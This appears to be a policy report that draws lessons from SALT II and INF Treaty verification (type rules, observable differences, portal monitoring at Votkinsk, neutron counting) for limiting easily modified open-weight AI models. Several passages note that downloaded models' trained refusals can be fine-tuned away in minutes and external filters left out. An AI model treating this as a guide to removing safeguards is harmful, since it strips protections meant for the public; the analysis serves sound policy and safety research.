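# What arms treaties teach about verifying limits on easily modified AI models

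## Why easily converted weapons and models are hard to limit

The US Air Force altered about 30 of its B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and later estimated that making them nuclear-capable again would cost about $4.5 million (Albon, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*, 2024). Similarly, if an AI developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes it for anyone to download, a person who downloads it can train the refusals away.

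Easily converted weapons and AI models are both convertible systems: a modification can switch them between a permitted role and a prohibited one. Reconversion is the return of a converted system to its prohibited role. Breakout is a move from compliance to a prohibited capability that is too quick for others to respond. Convertible systems are hard to limit because an observer who knows exactly what a system is today may still know little about what its owner will have next month.

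### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a party is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the party is keeping to an agreement. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011), a study for the US Congress, divides the work into stages. The treaty's text defines what is permitted and forbidden, sensors and inspectors collect data, and analysts use the data to assess the other side's forces. Political leaders then decide whether that assessment shows compliance and, if not, how to respond. Woolf calls verification almost always a matter of judgment because the data always leave some doubt. A working paper from Deep Cuts, a project on nuclear reductions, similarly describes detecting illegal activity as fairly technical, but judging it illegal and choosing a response as largely political.

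Whether a limit can be verified depends partly on the treaty's wording. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia each agreed to deploy no more than 2,200 strategic warheads, but they never agreed on which warheads counted. Each side declared its own number, and neither could check the other's.

National technical means are the satellites, radars and other remote sensors that a state uses to monitor another state from outside its territory. A state would run its satellites even without a treaty. On-site inspection takes place inside the other state's territory and requires a treaty that lets inspectors in. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), which Congress requested while the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was being negotiated, describes several kinds of inspection. Inspectors may compare weapons with the data the parties have exchanged,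 watch workers destroy or convert a weapon, guard the exits of a factory, or search a site the treaty does not list. These inspections expose secrets and cost money. The office thought that preparing some tens of American sites for Soviet inspectors might cost a few hundred million dollars, and preparing many hundreds might cost tens of billions.

### Models, safeguards and tools

Most of the AI models in question are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. Such a model consists mainly of weights, numbers learned during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computing hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the files on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files,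 so anyone can download, run and change the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to medical notes. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. These trained refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Filters, another kind, are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

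The developer of a closed model runs the filter where users cannot reach it, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such external safeguards trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated users. Developers can also train refusals into the weights, which users then download with the model, but according to the institute, a user can undo this training in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a model's safeguards survive deliberate modification of its weights.

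Tool access means connecting a model to search, code execution, networks or other software. It changes what the model can do without changing its weights. A model without tools can write a program, but tools also let it run the program, read the error message and try again.

### Cost, time and visibility

"Easy to modify" can mean that a change costs little, takes little time, or is invisible to outsiders. Changes often have only some of these properties, and a limit may work despite one of them but fail because of another.

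Reconverting the bombers would be cheap but not especially quick. The Air Force estimated that it would cost about $150,000 an aircraft, and an official in the bomber program called the work "relatively easy". Yet the estimated completion date was 2029, three years after the treaty limits were due to lapse. The maintenance schedule seems to explain the delay, since Albon reports that the service could do the work during planned maintenance, which it usually schedules two years ahead. A government in a hurry could presumably change that schedule, so the 2029 date reflects priorities as well as engineering.

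Other changes are quick only because the owner has prepared for them. In *Breakout Warning*, a RAND study that the US government declassified in 2025, Perry (1977) observed that the Soviet Union could turn its SS-20 missile into an intercontinental one by adding a third stage. Designing and building a stock of third stages would take time and money, but fitting them might then take very little of either.

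Whether a photograph can reveal a weapon's conversion depends on which parts change. According to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, nuclear-capable B-52s carry a pair of prominent antennas on the rear fuselage, which a photograph can show. Many other changes are internal. Perry wrote that American satellites in 1977 could show which cars had licence plates, but that still photographs alone could not reliably identify a strategic bomber or distinguish an intercontinental missile from a similar one that lacked a booster stage. He also warned that the usual early signs of deployment might never appear if a new weapon did not require builders to alter the landscape.

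Fine-tuning an open-weight model can be cheap, quick and hard to detect. Users work on a copy, on hardware they choose, and the result is another file much like the original. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can share and modify such models without oversight. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task. As Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), they track uranium and plutonium, which are rare, emit radiation and are the hardest part of a bomb to obtain.

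### When a limit gives timely warning

Detecting a violation helps only if there is time left to act on it. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration's later standard, "effective verification", also took in lesser violations that might need a political answer, although Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike in practice. The part about time can be put as an inequality:

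conversion time > detection time + response time

Conversion time runs from the first step of the change until the owner has enough converted systems to matter. Detection time starts at the same step and ends when the other party is sure enough to act, so it includes the weeks that analysts and leaders spend arguing over ambiguous signs. Response time runs from then until a countermeasure is in place. A limit offers timely warning only if conversion takes longer than detection and response combined.

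A hypothetical treaty permits a large transport aircraft but bans its bomber version. Conversion means cutting a bomb bay into the fuselage, and one state's factory would need 18 months to convert its fleet. Satellites would reveal the work after a month, and analysts would need two more months to be sure of what they were seeing. The other state would then need ten months to bring its own bombers out of storage. It would be ready 13 months after the conversion began, five months before the conversion was finished.

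Now suppose the aircraft already has a bomb bay and lacks only an electronic unit, which crews can fit across the whole fleet in six weeks. Detection still takes three months, and the response takes another ten. The converted fleet is therefore ready more than 11 months before the response is. Better monitoring would not solve this, because even a state that learned of the conversion on its first day would need ten months to respond to a change that takes six weeks. The solution has to be a faster response or a treaty that makes conversion slower.

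The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a related standard. According to its glossary, as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time needed to detect a diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into bomb components. When estimating the second time, the agency assumes that the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and made the non-nuclear parts. Matching the two times leaves no time to respond, so the inequality above is the stricter test.

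It is sensible to assume earlier preparation. Perry estimated that a new intercontinental missile took four to eight years to develop and deploy, which gave an observer many chances to notice. But preparation adds to the warning only if someone detects it, and Perry counted as a candidate for breakout any strategic weapon that a state could prepare in secret and then deploy in nine months or less.

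Response time is uncertain as well. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted in 1968 that satellites alone would reveal violations early enough for an effective response. Woolf writes that many analysts in the following decades thought even prompt detection would be wasted because the United States would lack either the forces or the political will to respond. Preparation can shorten the delay. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested maintaining factories that could build beyond the treaty's limits and continuing permitted research on weapons that could counter a breakout.

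If a conversion leaves no outside trace, it can go undetected indefinitely, so even a slow conversion may be finished before the other party finds out. The other party may learn of it from a defector or an intercepted message, or only when the owner uses the system. Parties that do not expect to be caught also have less reason not to cheat. Those who still want a limit need other evidence, perhaps from inspecting the inside of the system or monitoring an earlier step that does leave a trace. Alternatively, they can treat every item as converted instead of trying to tell which ones are.

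Dangerous modifications of open-weight models are also hard to respond to. Nobody can roll back a release, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, though halting downloads can slow the spread. A government that learns of such a modification can prepare defences against its use but cannot recall the copies.

### What a system is and what it could become

A rule can limit what a system is now or what it could become. These can differ for missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which can carry several warheads for different targets but can also be loaded with fewer than they have room for. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the Soviet Union had apparently tested its SS-N-23 submarine missile with as many as ten warheads, although START was to count it as carrying four. A submarine with 16 of these missiles would count as 64 warheads but would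 carry 160 if each missile were loaded to the tested maximum.

An inspector who counts four warheads on a missile in an open launch tube has checked what it carries now, but not how soon a crew could add six more. The office made the same distinction when it argued that, with adequate inspections, extra warheads need not be a cheating problem but might still be a breakout problem.

A limit on a system's present state lets its owner keep using it for permitted purposes, but protects the other parties only for as long as reconversion takes. A limit on potential gives more warning, but it restricts systems that nobody has misused. It also needs an agreed test of potential, because with enough work almost any large aircraft could carry a bomb. Under one such test, a type rule, once one item has shown a capability, every item of that type counts as having it. Another test is a functionally related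 observable difference, a visible feature that shows whether an aircraft can perform a restricted mission. If the parties have not settled which kind of limit they agreed to, they can disagree about whether the same machine complies. Russia complained about converted American bombers under New START, the 2010 treaty that expired in February 2026, because inspectors could follow the conversion procedure but could not confirm that the change was irreversible (Scappatura and Tanter, *After New START*, 2026).

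Rules for AI models contain the same ambiguity. Testing a model as released measures its present state, including its refusals. The UK AI Security Institute considers it crucial that evaluators also test the potential of open-weight models by fine-tuning them as an adversary would and measuring the worst result. A compute threshold, which triggers a rule once the computation used to train or modify a model passes a set amount, uses the model's past as a rough guide to what it can do. Tools complicate all three approaches. Even if an inspector could prove that the weights in use were identical to those an auditor had tested, the owner might have connected them to software the auditor never tried.

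### From treaties to models

Which of the methods that states developed for convertible weapons carry over to AI models, which fail, and why? Baker's comparison of nuclear verification with AI concentrates on training models on thousands of specialised chips. Modifying a finished model may need far less hardware, so a method that suits large training runs may not suit it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls the analogy methodological rather than strategic, which raises the separate question of whether governments would agree to a method even if it could work. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and a race that might leave one side permanently ahead may offer no such basis.

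The treaty evidence comes from SALT II (1979), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987), the dispute over cruise missiles at sea, and START and its successor, New START. The AI evidence comes from experiments in removing safeguards and in building models whose safeguards are hard to remove, measurements of how much more a model can do with tools and longer running time when its weights are unchanged, laws that already cover modified models, and proposals for international agreements.

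## Counting by type and by visible differences in SALT II

SALT II, the treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, set equal ceilings on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but neither country ratified it and it never entered into force. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. Soviet troops had just invaded Afghanistan. Both countries still honoured the terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

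### What the treaty limited and how each side would check

Most of the ceilings applied to launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold missiles. Silos are large and cannot move, so satellites can find and count them. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), SALT I limited launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. SALT II kept launchers as the main unit but also tried to limit what they held.

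*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, from the American Presidency Project, contains the treaty's text and the figures each side declared at signature. Weapons counted under each ceiling also count toward the one above it. A missile is "MIRVed" if it carries multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs).

| Ceiling | What counts | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
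|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | Launchers of intercontinental and submarine missiles, heavy bombers, and long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles | 550 | 608 |

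SALT II gave neither side a right to inspect the other's territory. At a National Security Council meeting in January 1975, Kissinger asked the chief American negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, whether Moscow would accept inspectors. "No, they won't," Johnson replied (*Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1975). Some American specialists had argued since 1965 that limits on launchers did not need inspectors, according to a declassified National Reconnaissance Office study.

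SALT II therefore relied on national technical means and tried to protect them. It barred each party from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors or deliberately concealing its forces from them. It also banned shelters over silos and the encryption of telemetry, the measurements a missile radios down during a test flight, when either would impede verification. The parties did not define when encryption would do so. In 1975 Kissinger had preferred not to raise encryption at all, because explaining the objection would have required the Americans to reveal what they could read.

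### The type rule

A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot count the warheads on the missile inside. SALT II dealt with this by using what each side had shown in flight tests, in four steps:

1. A missile type counts as MIRVed once its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if the owner has also tested it with one.
2. A launcher that contains or launches a MIRVed missile counts as a launcher developed and tested for such missiles.
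3. Every other launcher of that type then counts as well, apart from those used only for testing and training.
4. All of these launchers go into the MIRV ceilings, whatever is inside them on a given day.

The Soviet SS-18, a very large intercontinental missile, had one version with a single warhead and another with MIRVs. Kissinger's staff saw no way to tell the two versions' silos apart. Under the rule, every SS-18 silo would count as MIRVed, even if its missile carried only one warhead.

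American officials considered whether to allow a few MIRV tests before a missile type counted as MIRVed. A full development programme needed 15 to 20 flights, but a party could have completed one with only five permitted MIRV tests. On the other flights, the part of the missile that aims and releases the warheads could have practised its manoeuvres while releasing only one warhead. Preventing this would have required an agreed definition of a disguised MIRV test, so the officials chose the simpler rule that a single MIRV test made the type count. They reasoned that a party with no plans to deploy MIRVs on a missile had no need to test them on it.

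The treaty capped the number of warheads on each existing type of intercontinental missile at the highest number tested by May 1979. To stop either side from practising the release of extra warheads, it also barred the missile from making more release manoeuvres than that number on later test flights, whether or not a warhead came off.

A rule based on tests has a gap, which Carter pointed out to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in 1977. A state could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with MIRVs already proven on another missile. The treaty narrowed the gap by allowing each side only one new type of intercontinental missile. An existing missile counted as a new type if, for example, its length, diameter or launch weight changed by more than five percent, though the parties allowed for lighter loads of warheads and fuel.

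The treaty also fixed when a converted launcher began to count toward the MIRV total. A silo counted once the work on it first definitely showed that it was being converted for MIRVed missiles, and a submarine's launchers counted when the submarine first went to sea after their conversion. A launcher already in the total stayed there until its owner dismantled it, destroyed it or converted it under agreed procedures. The parties left those procedures to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled disputes about compliance.

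SALT II banned parts of one missile as well as the missile itself. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, or its third stage. American intelligence thought that the shorter-range SS-20 had been developed from the SS-16, and a stock of third stages was the preparation for breakout that had worried Perry in 1977. Counting launchers would not have revealed such a stock.

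### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule was hardest to settle at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In September 1976, Iklé reported to Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type the United States associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but nobody in Washington had hard evidence of the mix. Soviet negotiators said more than half the launchers held missiles without MIRVs. They had just agreed to count all other launchers of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, but they wanted these two fields treated as a special case.

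If the Soviet account was true, at least 91 of the 180 launchers would count as MIRVed without holding a MIRVed missile. Those 91 launchers equaled 11 percent of the eventual ceiling of 820. If the account was false, or if crews later replaced the SS-11s, an exemption would have let the Soviet Union deploy up to 180 MIRVed missiles outside the count.

Gromyko gave way a year later. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Carter in late September 1977 that the question was "artificially contrived", because American satellites could see the features that distinguished MIRVed launchers from the others. He then agreed to count all the launchers at both fields toward the 820, including those the Soviet Union said were not MIRVed. He called the decision painful and tied it to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy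 missiles such as the SS-18, the missiles that most worried the Americans.

This settled the count at the two fields but not what would happen if either side built more launchers that looked alike. In January 1978, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Brzezinski, 1978) instructed the American delegation to seek a rule that MIRVed and unMIRVed missiles would not in future occupy launchers that looked the same from the outside. The treaty counts every intercontinental missile launcher in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas in the MIRV totals. It also requires visible differences between the two kinds of launcher whenever a party builds or converts them after the treaty enters into force.

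The second clause did not apply to work already under way, and it did not make the United States count its Minuteman II silos as MIRVed. Kissinger had told the council that there were no external differences between silos for the Minuteman II, which had one warhead, and the Minuteman III, which was MIRVed. Yet the United States declared 550 launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs it had planned. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger observed in 1975 that Soviet officials could follow the American programme through testimony to Congress. American officials had no such source about Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had to accept the more cautious count.

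### Aircraft and their visible differences

SALT II listed the heavy bombers of 1979 by name as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 (Bear) and Myasishchev (Bison). Every aircraft of these types counted unless functionally related observable differences showed that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The treaty used the same test for bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles or ballistic missiles. The differences had to be verifiable by national technical means, and the owner could help, for instance by making the aircraft easier to see.

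A difference had to be both visible and related to the mission. Removing a bomber's bomb bay and closing the fuselage with plain skin may qualify if satellites can see the change, because the mission requires a bomb bay. A distinctive fairing on the wing would be just as visible but would not qualify, because the aircraft could still drop bombs. However, the treaty set no minimum time or cost for reversing a difference, so an aircraft might pass the test and still be fairly quick to reconvert. This problem returned with later bomber conversions.

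The parties used a weaker test to decide whether a B-52 without long-range cruise missiles counted toward the limit of 1,320. The bomber still counted toward the ceiling of 2,400, but it could be left out of the 1,320 if any externally observable difference, such as the wing fairing, set it apart from B-52s equipped with those missiles.

The American figures suggest why this exception was needed. The United States had 1,046 launchers of MIRVed missiles and 573 heavy bombers, three of which were equipped for long-range cruise missiles in June 1979. If those three had caused all 573 bombers to be counted, the total would have been 1,619, or 299 above the ceiling. The weaker test let the United States equip some bombers without counting the rest. But a visible marking shows only which aircraft the owner has declared to be cruise missile carriers, and does not show that the others would be hard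 to convert.

The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that served as tankers, which refuel other aircraft in flight. They shared an airframe with a listed bomber, so they would have counted under the type rule. The Soviet Union agreed to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

The Tupolev-142 is an anti-submarine aircraft derived from the Tupolev-95. The parties declared it a different type in its current configuration and exempted it from the test of observable differences, adding that the exemption set no precedent. An observer would therefore have to know that configuration and watch for departures from it, with no agreed feature to look for.

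### The 600-kilometre rule

The treaty restricted air-launched cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres. These missiles are small, and their range depends on things a photograph does not show, such as how much fuel they hold. The parties again counted by type. If one missile flew more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of its type counted as long-range. A shorter-range version was exempt only if its external design distinguished it from the long-range one. The parties also defined range as the distance the missile could cover in its standard design mode until the fuel ran out. On paper, this prevented an owner from hiding a long-range missile by ending its test flights early.

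Drones raised a similar problem, since an unarmed pilotless aircraft can resemble a cruise missile. If a party tested or deployed one vehicle to deliver a weapon, all vehicles of that type counted as weapons. Unarmed vehicles stayed exempt if they looked different from armed ones. The treaty also banned converting unarmed drones into cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, or such missiles into unarmed drones. Without the second ban, a party could have relabelled its missiles as drones, removed them from the count and later turned them back.

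Satellites were less useful for checking the conversion ban than for checking the silo rules, because a crew could presumably install a warhead indoors. To supplement the ban, each party stated that it did not intend to fly unarmed drones of such range from aircraft during the treaty, except for target drones, and that it would give notice well in advance if its plans changed.

### The Backfire bomber

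The most bitter argument about convertibility concerned the Tupolev-22M, a Soviet bomber that the treaty did not list. NATO called it Backfire, and it entered service in the mid-1970s. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a US Air Force colonel's study of the dispute, gives it an unrefuelled combat radius of more than 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 kilometres) at high altitude, so it could strike targets across western Europe and far out at sea and return home. On a one-way flight at high altitude, it could also reach the United States and land in a third country. American agencies accepted that it had at least this marginal intercontinental range, although the CIA's estimate was substantially lower than the Defense Intelligence Agency's.

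Refuelling could make the marginal capability more useful. A Backfire that met a tanker on the way would no longer have to use nearly all its fuel to reach its target, and might be able to return. The aircraft had a refuelling probe, and Kissinger told Ford in 1975 that the main worry was a tanker force to extend its range. According to Croker, the Defense Department judged that the Soviet Union could also add fuel tanks under the aircraft or in its weapons bay relatively quickly and easily.

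Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, the head of the arms control agency, told senators in 1977 that satellites could detect the pairing of Backfires with tankers. The Americans had reason to be careful with this argument, because their own strategic bombers depended heavily on tankers and they did not want their tanker fleet brought into the talks.

Brezhnev told Ford at Helsinki in 1975 that the Backfire bomber could not be used against the United States. Ford wanted more, and in January 1976 Kissinger offered to cap the aircraft at 275 until 1982 without counting them as heavy bombers, but the Soviets refused. By September 1977 Gromyko was proposing a letter of assurances, and the two governments argued about its contents for nearly two years.

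At Vienna, Brezhnev read a statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the Backfire bomber intercontinental capability and would keep production at the present rate. Carter asked whether that meant 30 a year, and Gromyko would not answer. After a quarrel that ran into the next day, Brezhnev confirmed the figure. Carter responded that the United States was signing on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the treaty, according to the text in Federation of American Scientists (1979). Two months later, the White House told senators that any significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with the assurances. The Soviets replied that American interpretations did not bind them.

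Critics of the treaty thought that Backfire should count toward its limits. Senator Henry Jackson wrote this to Carter in 1977, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff consistently recommended it because the aircraft could reach the United States. Their position was consistent with how SALT II treated other weapons. The treaty counted SS-18 silos by what the missile could carry, and it counted the Bison, which Kissinger's briefing paper had rated as equal to Backfire in capability. A production limit of 30 a year also allowed about 195 more Backfires before the end of 1985.

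Defenders in the State Department and the arms control agency answered that the Soviet Union had built Backfire for missions in Europe and at sea. It was delivering the aircraft in nearly equal numbers to its long-range and naval air forces, and the naval deployments were consistent with that account. Defense Department officials called Backfire either the world's best medium bomber or its worst heavy one, and thought it would add little to the damage Soviet missiles could do. The defenders also valued the production limit and the American right to build an equivalent aircraft.

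Their stronger argument was that counting Backfire would have made agreement harder to reach. It would have reopened the Soviet demand to count American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. In 1975 the CIA projected up to 250 Backfires in the long-range air force by 1985. The Soviet Union already had to retire 254 launchers and bombers to reach 2,250, so counting that many Backfires would have nearly doubled the cuts. Brezhnev had also personally assured two presidents that Backfire was not a heavy bomber. By 1977 Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, cared more about protecting the American cruise missile than about Backfire.

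The evidence from deployment showed how the Soviet Union was using the bomber at the time, but critics worried about how it might use the bomber in a crisis. The assurances only partly addressed that worry. Vance himself was unsure in 1978 whether anyone could verify a ban on upgrading the bomber's range or payload.

The Backfire bomber also shows where the type rule fails. A MIRV flight test happened on a specific date, and the parties could agree that it changed a missile's status. No similar event marked when a medium bomber became a heavy one. Backfire's range varied with altitude, speed, payload and refuelling, and two American agencies with access to the same intelligence could not agree on it. A type rule for AI models would need a trigger more like a flight test.

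### The price of the type rule

The rule counted capability against each side's limit even if that side might not have been using it. The Soviet Union had to count single-warhead SS-18s and the SS-11s at the two disputed fields as MIRVed. American officials considered a broader version that would have counted every launcher at a missile base if any launcher there was MIRVed, and they found that it could use up much more of the limit. The Air Force was about to put 50 MIRVed Minuteman IIIs among the 200 silos at Malmstrom in Montana. Under the broader rule, all 200 would have counted, and the United States would have lost room for 150 MIRVed missiles. Kissinger's advisers classed that rule as desirable but of lower priority, and he recommended not raising it at first.

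The rule also gave the owner of a launcher counted as MIRVed a reason to load the missile fully, since leaving a single warhead on it earned nothing under the treaty. The rule discouraged MIRV tests on new missile types but weakened the case for restraint on types already tested.

Both governments accepted the rule because the ceilings were high and the alternatives were worse. In 1979 the Soviet Union declared 608 launchers of land-based MIRVed missiles, 212 below the limit of 820, even with every launcher in the disputed fields counted. Carl Duckett of the CIA had said in 1975 that the Soviet Union had no real motive to cheat when the permitted MIRV numbers were so high, and Kissinger thought this would make strict rules easier to negotiate. Under a tighter ceiling, each wrongly counted launcher would have been a greater loss. Without the rule, either the Soviet Union would have had to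 admit inspectors or the United States would have had to take its word about what was in each silo.

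## Telling a banned missile from a permitted one under the INF Treaty

SALT II limited how many weapons each side could keep, so negotiators spent much of their time deciding which ones counted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided most of that work by setting the limit at zero. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years and have none afterwards. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 2,692 missiles destroyed by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

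### A ban on a whole class

The ban depended on a missile's range, not its warhead. After the deadline, any Soviet SS-20 missile that an inspector found was a violation, whether it carried nuclear warheads, conventional ones or none. The treaty did not provide for counting or dismantling warheads, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, their owners could reuse them on weapons the treaty didn't cover.

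A complete ban was also easier to verify than a small quota. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each side could keep missiles with a total of 100 warheads, none in Europe. Under that limit, production, training and flight tests could have continued, and inspectors would have had to count the remaining missiles. Gorbachev accepted a complete ban the following July. The final text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, prohibited both sides from producing or flight-testing the missiles, and from possessing even one stage or launcher after the deadline for eliminating them.

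The treaty kept SALT II's type rule for missiles and launchers. It also counted any sealed canister of the type used for a banned ballistic missile as a complete missile, unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that it was something else.

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It still allowed missiles of that range on ships and aircraft, as well as ground-launched missiles with shorter or longer ranges. The difficult cases were permitted missiles just outside the ban, which could look much like banned ones.

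### The SS-25 exception

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, a mobile missile with two stages, three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union wanted to keep building the SS-25, a mobile missile with three stages and one warhead, whose range of 10,500 kilometres put it outside the ban. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in canisters of similar size and weight. The clearest measurable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

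The treaty let each side build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, as long as that side did not also build a stage resembling the banned missile's other stage. Without that condition, a factory could have made close copies of both stages of the banned SS-20 and called them parts of a different missile.

American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union would hide SS-20s in SS-25 canisters. It could do this at the factory where it assembled the SS-25, or in the field, because it planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. The two governments agreed on a different check for each place.

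### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Soviet plant that assembled the SS-25, in the closed Urals city of Votkinsk, had also assembled the SS-20. American negotiators particularly insisted on a permanent watch there, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The first 24 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988. Under the rules described in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 inspectors could live beside the plant, patrol its fence and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside.

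Large shipments had to leave through a single gate with one rail line and one road. The plant gave at least 30 minutes' warning of each shipment and declared whether it held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. If the plant declared no such missile, inspectors could look inside any railcar 14 metres or longer. If it declared one, they could measure the canister and X-ray part of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile.

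Soviet inspectors received similar rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The United States was not building a look-alike there, so these rights were mainly for reciprocity. After the second year, if the Soviet Union stopped assembling look-alike missiles for 12 months, both sides would lose the right to monitor the other's factory until assembly resumed.

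The X-ray machine, CargoScan, had to show the length and diameter of the second stage without revealing much else. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed on 21 December 1989, confined the image to two strips along the top and bottom edges of that stage. Soviet staff could shield everything outside the agreed area and place detectors on the railcar to check where the beam had gone. If the image covered too much, the Americans had to erase it and start again. Each point in the image represented 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two second stages would cover about 28 points.

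### The CargoScan dispute of 1990

This detailed agreement did not settle when the machine could start operating. The Americans declared CargoScan ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules. Lifflander (2015), one of the inspectors, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the officials also worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design.

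On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans asked to scan it and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move it into a building in the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days while their governments argued. The plant faced fines for late delivery.

On 9 March the Soviets said the railcar was leaving. The American commander protested and asked to see inside the canister. The Soviets removed its cover, and inspectors with flashlights saw three stages, consistent with an SS-25. Two more missiles left that day after only manual inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, but Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures.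 By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles.

The Soviet Union let foreign inspectors live at the gate of a secret factory and was willing to open a canister in front of them, but it resisted an imaging machine whose output it did not fully control. The right to open canisters kept the dispute from becoming worse, because inspectors could still identify the missile that had caused it. Imaging began almost 22 months after the treaty entered into force, well over halfway through the three years allowed for destroying the missiles. Until then, inspectors relied on outside measurements and eight canister openings a year.

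### Counting warheads from outside a canister

Inspectors at former SS-20 bases had no X-ray machine and could generally examine an SS-25 canister only from the outside, but the inspection protocol let them use radiation detectors to identify the missile inside. A missile's nuclear warheads emit fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Dupree notes in *Radiation detection in treaty verification* that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with nuclear components.

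An American team took benchmark measurements at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The December 1989 memorandum sets out the full procedure:

1. The Soviet side presents nine canisters of each type, and the Americans choose two SS-20s and two SS-25s. Soviet staff measure the neutrons at up to 97 points around each canister with American detectors while the inspectors watch.
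2. The Americans choose one of the measured canisters of each type for the Soviets to open. This confirms that the benchmarks come from the right missiles.
3. At a later inspection, the team measures each SS-25 canister at up to 14 of the same points, taking at least two readings at each.
4. If every result is within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark for that point, the missile counts as permitted.
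5. If any result differs by more than 50 percent, the Soviets must open the canister.
6. Whatever the results, the team then chooses one canister at the base, which the Soviets must open.

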